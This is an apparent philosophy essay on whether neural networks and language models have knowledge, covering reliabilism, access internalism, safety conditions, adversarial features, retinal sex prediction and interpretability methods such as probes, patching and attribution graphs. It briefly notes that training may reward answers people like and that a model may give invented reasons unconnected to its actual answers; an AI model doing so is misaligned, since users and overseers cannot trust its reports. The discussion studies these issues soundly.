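Some externalists agree that Norman lacks knowledge but deny that his lack of access is the reason. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga argues that true beliefs amount to knowledge only if they come from faculties that are working properly, in the kind of environment they suit, according to a good design plan aimed at truth. "Design" here can include evolution. BonJour gives no history for Norman's power, so his story leaves open how the power is supposed to work. Truetemp fits this diagnosis less well, because the surgeon presumably designed the device to produce accurate thoughts. Nor does it help to reply that the device is not part of Truetemp's own design, because a cochlear implant is not part of a child's own design either, and a small child who hears the doorbell through one surely knows that it rang.

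A trained network has more of a history than Norman. A mechanism that counts presses exists because it gave right answers in training, roughly as eyes exist because they helped animals to see. But if the network were trained on the file with the blanks, a mechanism that looks for blanks would exist for the same reason. Plantinga's condition about the environment rules that mechanism out on a clean file, but not on the file used in its training.

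A language model's initial training rewards correct prediction of the next token, even in false sentences, so the resulting mechanisms may not be aimed at truth. Later training can reward correct answers, but it can also reward answers that people like. Whether a model has the right sort of history therefore depends on what its training rewarded on the task in question.

BonJour could also say that Norman knows no more about the history of his clairvoyance than about its reliability. If clairvoyance had evolved in Norman's family over thousands of years and he didn't know this, he would still have no reason to bet on where the President is. The proper-function view explains why an externalist might deny that Norman has knowledge, but it doesn't make the bet any more reasonable.

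### How much awareness?

Goldman's point about young children and animals also counts against a strict access requirement. A toddler knows there is milk in her cup, and a dog knows where its bowl is, although neither can think about whether vision is reliable. An internalist can answer that the toddler is aware of how the milk looks, and that this is all the access she needs.

Michael Bergmann's *Justification without Awareness* (2006) presents a dilemma for this kind of answer. Suppose the requirement is strong, so that the believer must be aware of what supports the belief and must also take it to be relevant to whether the belief is true. The thought that it is relevant helps only if it is justified too, so the believer must also be aware of something that supports that thought, and take that to be relevant. The same requirement then applies again at each step, and nobody has the endless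 series of more and more complicated thoughts needed to meet it.

If instead the requirement is weak and mere awareness is enough, it doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. Suppose Norman feels a tingle whenever his power is at work but has never connected the tingle with being right. He is aware of something that reliably goes with true beliefs, but from his standpoint it is still an accident that his belief about the President is true. Similarly, a network that printed its count of the presses next to each answer would gain little if it couldn't use the count to judge the answer.

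BonJour later held that experience can justify some beliefs directly, which is meant to stop the series. It is unclear what would play that role in a network. Bergmann's argument seems to show at least that BonJour's reason for requiring access can't support requiring it for every justified belief. It leaves open the weaker claim that a believer with access is better off than one without.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

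Ernest Sosa's distinction between two grades of knowledge makes room for that claim. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can be accurate, it can be skilful, and it can be accurate because it is skilful, in which case he calls it *apt*. A gust of wind that blows a skilful shot off course, followed by another that blows it back, leaves the shot accurate and skilful but not apt. *Animal knowledge* is apt belief. *Reflective knowledge* requires, in addition, an apt belief that the first belief is apt. With $K$ for animal knowledge and $K^+$ for reflective knowledge, this gives

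$$K^+p \leftrightarrow KKp.$$

The toddler and the dog have animal knowledge. So does the network that counts presses, if it has beliefs at all, since its answers are right because of its ability to count. Norman and Truetemp arguably have it too, but they lack the second $K$. The formula also avoids Bergmann's endless series, because the second-order belief only has to be apt and doesn't require a third belief about it.

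The formula doesn't require the knower to describe its method. If the hypothetical adder that fails on long chains of carries could reliably tell which of its sums were sound, it would have much of what the second $K$ requires, even if it could say nothing about how it adds. In an earlier paper (1985), Sosa asked for more, including an understanding of how the belief comes about. A network that can't report its shortcut could perhaps satisfy the formula, but it could hardly meet the 1985 standard.

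### Why reasons can't disappear altogether

Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), accepts that people can sometimes know things without being able to give reasons. He calls this the Founding Insight of reliabilism, and the chicken-sexer is one of his examples. But he thinks reliabilists are wrong to conclude that an account of knowledge can leave out reasons entirely.

Brandom's explanation focuses on the person who credits someone with knowledge. When a hatchery manager says that a sexer knows a chick is male, she attributes a belief to him, endorses it herself, and treats his saying "male" as a good reason to think that the chick is male. She has this reason even if the sexer has none. Reliability counts towards knowledge because somebody can use it in an inference.

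Brandom also argues that a response counts as a belief only if the creature can use it in reasoning. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and may be as reliable as a person. On his view it still doesn't believe anything is red, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that what is red all over isn't green. A community whose members all responded reliably but never reasoned would therefore have no beliefs, and so no knowledge. He concludes that knowledge without reasons can occur only in isolated cases, among people who give reasons for most other things.

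This depends on Brandom's theory of meaning, which a defender of animal knowledge will probably reject. On that theory, the light-switch network is like the parrot, because it infers nothing from "on". A language model, by contrast, can usually produce the inference that one more press will turn the light off, so it wouldn't be disqualified as a knower just because it couldn't fully report on one skill. A user who credits the model with knowledge still needs a reason to think it is reliable, as the hatchery manager does.

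Brandom also uses a version of the generality problem. A driver sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts, which are rare in the rest of the state. He is unreliable at identifying barns in the district but reliable across the state as a whole, and Brandom thinks the facts alone don't determine which area counts. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this problem doesn't undermine an account based on conditional probabilities, that is, on how likely someone is to hold a belief if it is true and how likely if it is false. If he is right, an attributor isn't needed to settle what reliability means, though his reply doesn't affect the argument about the parrot.

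### Language models and human standards

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies Sosa's distinction to language models. He argues that they have something like animal knowledge, because they generalise from data and are increasingly reliable, but lack reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the reasons their information is well founded. In his view, they reliably pass on what people have already justified. He fears that people who hand their thinking over to such systems will lose the habit of understanding things for themselves, and that society will then produce less reflective knowledge.

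Hila's standard for knowledge is stricter than Sosa's. He says that a belief can be knowledge only if reasons support it as premises, which would exclude the animal knowledge he grants to language models. He also moves between two kinds of access. The definition of reflective knowledge that he takes from Sosa requires awareness that one's belief-forming process is reliable, while his main example, a proof about infinite numbers, requires a grasp of the reasoning itself. A mathematician who forgets a proof but remembers checking it has the first kind of access without the second, and a model might too.

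The evidence that models lack access to their reasons is weak. Hila points to hallucinations, plausible outputs that are false or nonsensical. These count more against reliability, which he is inclined to grant, than against access, since a person with excellent access to her reasons can also be wrong. The claim that models only pass on what people have justified also doesn't fit every learned shortcut. Nobody had worked out the answers to the light-switch strings in advance and written down reasons that the network could repeat.

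The worry about people depends on a further premise, that specialists will stop checking the model's results. By his own account, nobody can check everything. Commuters rely on engineers when they cross a bridge, and this is acceptable because engineers apply reflective standards in their own field and everyone keeps some check on their sources. Relying on a language model would be no worse if specialists went on checking its results. The damage comes when engineers stop checking, and they would stop just as easily if the model understood bridges perfectly, because a source that is always right gives people little incentive to learn. Distinguishing between kinds of knowledge can't settle whether specialists do stop, because that is a question about human behaviour.

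Still, the damage would be harder to repair because the model has no access to its reasons. If an engineer defers to such a system and the bridge starts to crack, perhaps nobody can explain the calculation, whereas a colleague who understood it could.

### Reported reasons and operative ones

All of this assumes that the reasons a knower reports are the ones that produced its belief. BonJour objects that Norman can give no reason for believing that the President is in New York. Suppose he instead explained that presidents usually visit New York in the autumn. If this played no part in his belief, he would be like Lehrer's lawyer, who has a sound argument but relies on the cards. He would also handle new evidence worse, since he might give up the correct belief his clairvoyance gave him on hearing that the President had cancelled his autumn travel.

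A language model can nearly always give a reason when asked, but it may have invented that reason, so being able to give reasons doesn't show that a model has access to the grounds of its answers. The access view therefore favours a system that reasons explicitly only if its answers are based on the reasons it writes, and arguments about Norman or Truetemp can't establish that they are.

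## The view that the answer must rest on the right features

A network can have a good record because it relies on a coincidence that persists, and a language model can produce an excellent reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Some philosophers conclude that neither a good record nor an ability to give reasons is enough for knowledge. On their view, an answer must also depend on features that are properly connected with the truth. The number of presses is properly connected with whether the light is on, but a blank at the end of the line is not, however well it has predicted the answer so far.

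Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this view to neural networks. He focuses mainly on their users, who he thinks should trust an output only if they are in a position to know that it is true. He starts with a Covid detector that relied partly on the space above the patient's shoulders in an X-ray. A reliabilist would object to this only if it made the detector wrong too often. Vandenburgh suspects that such a detector couldn't give its users knowledge even if it were nearly always right.

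### Stopped clocks and blue buses

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is a standard illustration. Someone glances at a clock that reads 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The clock has stopped, but by chance that is the right time. The belief is true, and it seems justified because clocks are usually right. Yet hardly anyone would say that this person knows the time.

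Vandenburgh points out that the comparison with a network is imperfect. Looking at clocks is a good method, and the bad luck comes from the surroundings, but a network that relies on the wrong feature depends on luck whenever it uses that feature. He therefore prefers a comparison with a legal thought experiment. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A court that always blamed the company in such cases would be right about 80% of the time, but it wouldn't know that the company was responsible for this crash, because the market share would be the same whoever caused it.

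Some classifiers are in this position. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that outputs "healthy" for everybody is right 98% of the time, but a doctor learns nothing about any patient from it. The comparison fits most learned shortcuts less well. The network that looks for blanks responds to the particular string, and within its file the blank is excellent evidence. The network is more like a witness who identifies the bus company by the colour of the bus, in a city where any company could paint its buses blue.

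Vandenburgh also appeals to the idea that people need knowledge before they stop inquiring or act, which is too strong as a general rule. A doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance of a dangerous infection may be right to start treatment at once. The Blue Bus case is persuasive because the court would be punishing somebody, so it gives less support to the claim that anyone who relies on an output needs knowledge.

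### Safety

On this account, the clock-watcher and the court both lack *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers spell this out with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been, some closer to the actual world than others. In a very close world the time is 8:15 but the clock still reads 8:14, so the same belief is false. For a classifier, Vandenburgh asks whether the output would be true in every close world where the network gives it.

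His version needs a small change for arithmetic. Recall the invented adder that fails on long chains of carries but gets 4,444,445 + 5,555,555 right. Its output, 10,000,000, is the correct sum in every possible world, so it would count as safe no matter how the network arrived at it. It is better to look at close inputs, whatever the network outputs for them. Write $C(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, $T(x)$ for the right answer and $d$ for the distance between two inputs. The output on $x$ is safe if

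$$C(x') = T(x') \quad \text{whenever } d(x, x') < \varepsilon \text{ and the network handles } x' \text{ in the same way as } x.$$

The adder's lucky sum is unsafe, because the network gets nearly all similar sums wrong. The output "on" for 1011 is safe if the network counts presses, because changing any one symbol reverses the right answer and the network's output changes with it. The network that looks for blanks may also be right about 1011, but its answer is unsafe, because whoever compiled the file could easily have left a blank after an "off" string.

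This also suggests a practical test. Suppose a network labels birds in photographs as gulls or warblers, and an engineer suspects that it relies on the water in the background. The engineer can put a warbler in front of the same water. If the output is still "gull", the network's correct labels for gulls on water were unsafe. Vandenburgh notes that such a network might be very reliable in ordinary use, since gulls are usually near water, so the engineer might never discover the problem from its record alone.

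Safety doesn't require a network to ignore everything irrelevant, as he shows with a tiny example. A model has to report $x$, which is 0 or 1, and it also receives an unrelated number $y$, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and outputs 1 if $z$ is above 0.5. When $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant $y$ affects the computation but never the answer, so every output is safe. The driver who sees a real barn among fakes is in the opposite position. He relies on the right features, but he could easily have been looking at a fake, so his belief is unsafe.

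So safety and reliance on the right features are different conditions. If they conflict, safety seems more important, at least for someone deciding whether to believe the output. Finding that a network uses an irrelevant feature is then a good reason to look for close cases where it fails, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

### Who decides what is close

How well the definition works depends on its measure of distance, $d$. The average difference between corresponding pixels is an obvious choice for images, but it can be large even when two situations are almost the same. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, for example, nearly every pixel in the X-ray may change. Vandenburgh also imagines a hacker who makes a healthy patient's X-ray identical to a sick patient's. The distance between those images is zero, though a great deal would have to happen to get from one situation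 to the other. He concludes that no technical measure can simply replace the philosophical notion of closeness.

He suggests that a possible error may count as close if its probability, given the network's output, is above some threshold. This makes safety depend on where people use the network. A warbler by the water may be a remote possibility on the open coast but a close one in a zoo. The suggestion also explains why he thinks users can usually ignore deliberate attacks on a network's inputs, since these undermine users' knowledge only where they are likely enough. Similarly, somebody could paint a mule to look like a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras.

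The threshold brings back the generality problem, though, because the verdict depends on how finely somebody divides the cases. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a network's output "gull" could be wrong in 50 different ways, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each error would count as remote, so the output would be safe, yet it would be false 25% of the time. Grouping the 50 errors together as "some other bird" would make it unsafe. Adding up the probabilities of the errors would avoid the problem, but then safety would be much the same as reliability in situations like this one, which many reliabilists already care about.

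The facts about a coast or a zoo determine how likely each kind of bird is, but the people who use the network or are harmed by its mistakes have to decide how much risk of error is too much. Vandenburgh's view is therefore closer to reliabilism than it first appears. Its main advantage is that it directs attention to particular outputs and to cases that haven't happened yet, where an overall success rate can be misleading.

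### Knowing how and understanding

A network could give safe answers and still lack something that people value in an expert. Gilbert Ryle, writing in the 1940s, distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. His example was a person who makes good jokes but "cannot tell us or himself any recipes for them". In Ryle's view, the skill usually comes first, and someone later extracts the rules to teach beginners. A chess player may forget how to state the rules and still follow them.

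*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that this is the kind of knowledge neural networks have, and contrasts it with *knowledge with a rationale*, in which a theory explains why a rule holds. In an example taken from Leibniz, ancient peoples had always seen day and night alternate within 24 hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, where the sun can stay up or down for much longer. Astronomy explains both the pattern and the exception. A rationale can therefore show where a rule will stop working, which a long record of success in familiar places can't do.

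Ryle himself might not have said that networks know how to do things. He denied that a well-regulated clock is intelligent just because it keeps good time, and he expected someone who knows how to do a thing to notice and correct lapses. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does neither by itself, although a language model that can check its own work may come closer. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* recommends asking for a performance and seeing whether it succeeds. A weakness of this test is that the network that looks for blanks would pass it on the original file.

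The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a network's opacity doesn't have to stop scientists from using it to understand the world. The greater obstacle is what she calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. A skin cancer classifier has relatively little link uncertainty because dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to disease. Someone could therefore learn from the classifier without tracing each multiplication. But a complete list of a network's weights wouldn't remove the uncertainty if nobody knew why the features it used were related to the answer.

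This gives researchers a reason to want familiar features, which they have evidence about, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar features are wrong.

### Features that people do not see

Calling some features "right" may reflect a prejudice. Shoulders in an X-ray and water behind a bird look like the wrong features because people already know what Covid and gulls are. If a network found a real connection that nobody knew about, that connection might look just as irrelevant.

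Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that networks use patterns that people can't see. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations change real patterns in the data, which are useful for classification but easy to reverse. Many researchers had previously regarded these mistakes as quirks of the networks.

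They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is also *robust* if this stays true when an opponent makes the worst small change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] > 0.$$

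Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and small changes to the pixels can shift it by at most 0.1. In the worst case $y \cdot f$ is still 0.9, so the feature is robust. Suppose a faint texture also gives +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, but small changes can shift it by 2. Then $y \cdot f$ can fall to −1, so the texture is not robust. The two features are equally useful on ordinary pictures, and training that rewards only accuracy favors neither.

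To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture, say of a dog, adjusted its pixels slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this throughout a training set, so the pictures looked simply mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when they had picked the false labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%.

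A stricter version of the experiment assigned the false labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every picture of a dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and do very badly on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned much from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if networks normally rely on such features, an explanation of a network's answer can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only the dog's ears leaves out part of what produced the answer, while a complete one would include patterns that people have no words for.

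These results don't show that the invisible features are properly connected with being a dog. The test pictures came from the same collection as the originals, so a good score on them can't rule out a cue like the blanks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible patterns that are tied to visible features from those that are only artefacts of the dataset. Some adversarial examples may not involve features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular network.

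The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up the result in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The riddle comes from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both predictions about the next one. Goodman answered that people should project "green" because it has a history of use in successful predictions. This nearly equates the right features with the familiar ones, and a network has no such history to draw on.

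Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of artefacts before they can say which of a network's strange features are real. One of his comparisons is with lens flare, the bright spots in a photograph taken towards the sun. The spots are not objects in the scene, but someone who knows how they arise can use them to work out where the sun was. So an artefact may be misleading or informative, depending on how one interprets it. He also points to an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance for most of the images, which suggests that not all of these features are completely alien.

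The best reply to the charge of prejudice is that proper connection depends on whether the feature would still go with the truth if the lighting, camera or background changed, not on whether anyone recognises it. People can test this for a feature they can't name, and a familiar feature can fail the test, as water does when it is used to identify gulls.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

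Photographs of the retina provide a real case. Eye doctors had examined retinas for more than 150 years without learning to tell men's from women's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, mainly to estimate risks of heart disease. The networks also predicted sex with an *AUC* of 0.97, which means that, given one randomly chosen photograph from a man and one from a woman, they give the man's the higher score for "male" 97% of the time. The AUC was the same for 12,026 further patients from a British research collection and 999 from American diabetes screening. The journal version, published in 2018, surprised many ophthalmologists.

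Poplin and colleagues also mapped the regions that mattered, and for sex the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye. But the maps came from smaller, separately trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97. They also don't show which features of a region matter.

Other researchers tried to identify the features. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time. They report that colleagues had suggested features ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. One idea was that women's two X chromosomes might produce a distinctive pattern of light-sensitive cells, because only one is active in each cell. To test this, they gave the network 36 photographs from people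 with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome. It classified 33 as female, so they rejected the idea.

They then covered parts of the photographs with grey squares and recorded how the output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the region for sharp vision, did in about half. Measurements of the size and position of the disc and the fovea, the small pit at the macula's centre, didn't separate the sexes well. After studying hundreds of photographs by eye, the team noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels differed between men and women. A Japanese group led by Takehiro Yamashita had reached a similar conclusion from known anatomy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* recounts that the group also found higher green and blue intensities and a more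 oval disc in women's photographs. Together, the group's measurements gave an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults.

So researchers have identified some of the differences between the sexes, but probably not all that the networks use. Dieck and colleagues set up an online quiz that taught people to use the vessel angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, only slightly better than chance. The page of instructions that turned beginners into competent chicken-sexers worked far better. Small angles are hard to judge by eye, which may partly explain the low score, so the result doesn't prove that the network relied on something else. But the 2026 study *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' success as elusive.

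Poplin and colleagues drew their test patients from the same two sources as their training data, so their network might have relied partly on some peculiarity of those sources instead of the right features. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, ran a more informative test. Their network had an AUC of 0.93 and was right on 86.5% of photographs from the British collection. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera, it was right 78.6% of the time. Almost all of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, for whom accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% for everyone else.

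The second figure suggests that the network relied on something in the eye rather than on a peculiarity of the British collection. The first is harder to interpret. Disease may have destroyed some of the evidence, or the network may have mistaken signs of disease for signs of sex. Its outputs for these patients are much less safe either way, but it used the wrong features only if it made that mistake.

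Networks may also rely on confounding factors, since the men and women in a collection may differ in age or health. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. Two networks still distinguished the sexes, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. In earlier work by the same group, ophthalmologists had done no better than chance. The networks' scores are lower than those of earlier networks, but Delavari and colleagues trained on only 2,071 photographs, while Poplin and colleagues used about 1.8 million. The lower scores therefore don't show that the earlier networks relied on confounding factors.

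The networks probably use real anatomical differences that doctors had overlooked. If so, anyone who insists on the right features should accept these, whether or not a doctor can name them. Requiring familiar features would have meant rejecting a correct method. People can also learn to recognize an unfamiliar feature once they know where to look, as the vessel angles show.

### Questions on which the views part

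Much of the disagreement between the three views turns on questions of fact:

- What do networks actually compute? If a network with an excellent record turns out to use an exact shortcut, a reliabilist and a defender of the right features can both approve of it. They disagree if it uses a spurious cue that has so far been dependable.
- Can a model report its grounds, and does the computation behind the answer also cause the report? This matters far more to access internalists than to reliabilists.
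- Do the steps in a chain of thought produce the answer that follows them? The access internalist's case for explicit reasoning depends on this.
- Which shortcuts fail when conditions change, and how soon? If reliance on the wrong features nearly always leads to errors in use, the reliabilist will usually reach the same verdict as Vandenburgh, only later.
- Can a model tell when its shortcut is failing? Sosa's reflective knowledge depends largely on this ability.

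## How shortcuts are found inside a network

Researchers can often work out what a network's answers depend on without asking the network. The simplest way is to change the input and see how the output changes. If they have access to the activations, they can also check whether these contain a particular piece of information, or overwrite them during a forward pass. Overwriting gives the strongest evidence about the computation, but it takes the most work and can still mislead.

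### Paired inputs

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to solve sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture.

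The same kind of test works on a network. For example, a researcher can show a bird classifier a warbler in front of water, or run 1011 through a light-switch network with and without a blank at the end. To find out how Claude recognised Kelsey Piper, a researcher could give it one of her passages and a version with the same content in a different style. If the model named her only for the original, that would be decent evidence that it uses style, and much better evidence than its own explanation.

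These tests are proper experiments, but the tester has to think of the cue. An engineer who never suspected the blank wouldn't remove it. The tester also can't use outputs to distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. One network might add up all the presses and take the remainder, while another combines the symbols in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Both would be right about every string, so the tester has to look inside a network to find out which method it uses.

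### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact about the input from a network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. If $x$ is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe for a yes-or-no question computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is above zero. The researcher collects activations for many inputs with known answers, adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit them, and tests the probe on new inputs.

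A probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. The network that detects blanks may still carry information about the presses through its early layers, because training didn't remove it. A probe could then predict with high accuracy whether there were more than two presses, even though the network's answer depended only on the blank.

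Another problem is that the probe might learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a *control task*. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned them, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang measure the difference:

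$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For example, a large probe might score 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scored 95% and 65% would have a selectivity of 30 points. The simpler probe is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy. But even a selective probe can find information that the network never uses.

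### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations that seem to carry it. One way to do this is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. Suppose an engineer suspects that one activation in a light-switch network holds the number of presses. She can test this with 1011, for which the answer is "on", and 1001, for which it is "off":

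1. Run the network on 1011 and save the suspected activation.
2. Run it on 1001 and confirm that the output is "off".
3. Run it on 1001 again, but overwrite the activation with the saved value and let the later layers carry on from there.

If the output is now "on", the activation carries something that affects the answer, though it might not be the number of presses. If there was a blank after 1011 but not after 1001, the activation might carry the blank. It might also carry only the third symbol, where the two strings differ. So the engineer should also try pairs like 1011 and 1101, which have the same number of presses in different places. If the activation carries the number of presses, swapping it between these two strings should not change the output.

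*Ablation* removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then fails at a task, it presumably needed the component. But the component may never normally have an activation of zero, so the later layers could fail because of the unusual input and not because of the missing information. Using the average reduces this risk. Checking that the ablation doesn't affect other tasks also helps, since damaging almost any large part of a network will make it worse at something.

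A single component rarely explains an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that analysing features describes activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours come from components that interact across layers. Researchers therefore look for a *circuit*, a subset of the components that carries out the task. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything else and measure how well the remainder performs. A common measure of *circuit faithfulness* is

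$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, "full" is the intact network and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full network is right 98% of the time, the circuit alone 92% and the empty network 50%, which is what guessing would give. Then

$$F = \frac{0.92 - 0.50}{0.98 - 0.50} = 0.875.$$

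The circuit accounts for 87.5% of the network's performance above chance. This figure does not measure whether a model's statements about itself are faithful.

$F$ can be high even when the circuit and the network often disagree, because it compares averages. If the network is wrong on 2% of inputs and the circuit is wrong on a different 2%, $F$ is 1, although their outputs differ on 4% of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure called *circuit error*, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs (4% in this example). This is the better measure for anyone interested in grounds, because a good explanation of a network should also predict its mistakes.

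### Sparse features and attribution graphs

It's hard to know which components of a large language model to test. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activations using many *sparse features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match something a person can name, like a place or a grammatical pattern.

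Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such features to trace how a language model reaches a particular output. They left the model's attention mechanism in place but replaced the other main part of each layer with a stand-in made of sparse features. Training pushed the stand-in to match the original part's outputs while keeping few features active. The largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. (They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or was more than 80% confident.)

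The stand-in's output matches the network's only half the time, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add the stand-in's errors back in to make the outputs match exactly. They acknowledge that matching outputs don't guarantee that the stand-in and the network use the same mechanism.

The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

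$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. A source with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. If two other sources contribute 0.8 and −0.3, the target receives 2.0 in total, and it becomes active if that is above its threshold. So each feature's input is a sum of contributions that a person can inspect.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues delete the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. "National" had little influence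 in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method doesn't explain, because it shows only what information attention carries from one token to another, not why.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it. In one test, which Šekrst and Geld describe, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Although the feature came from the stand-in, changing it changed the original model's answer, which is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step about Texas. Ameisen and colleagues report that such tests generally agree with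 their graphs, with some deviations. They also applied the method to adding small numbers.

However, the method often fails to explain an answer. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published examples come from that quarter, so they probably make language models look easier to understand than they are.

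### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have used nearly all of these methods on networks trained to play Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

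In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of squares, such as C5 and D6, with no rules or description of the board, and it had to predict the next square. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible openings, and retrained the network. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

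Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

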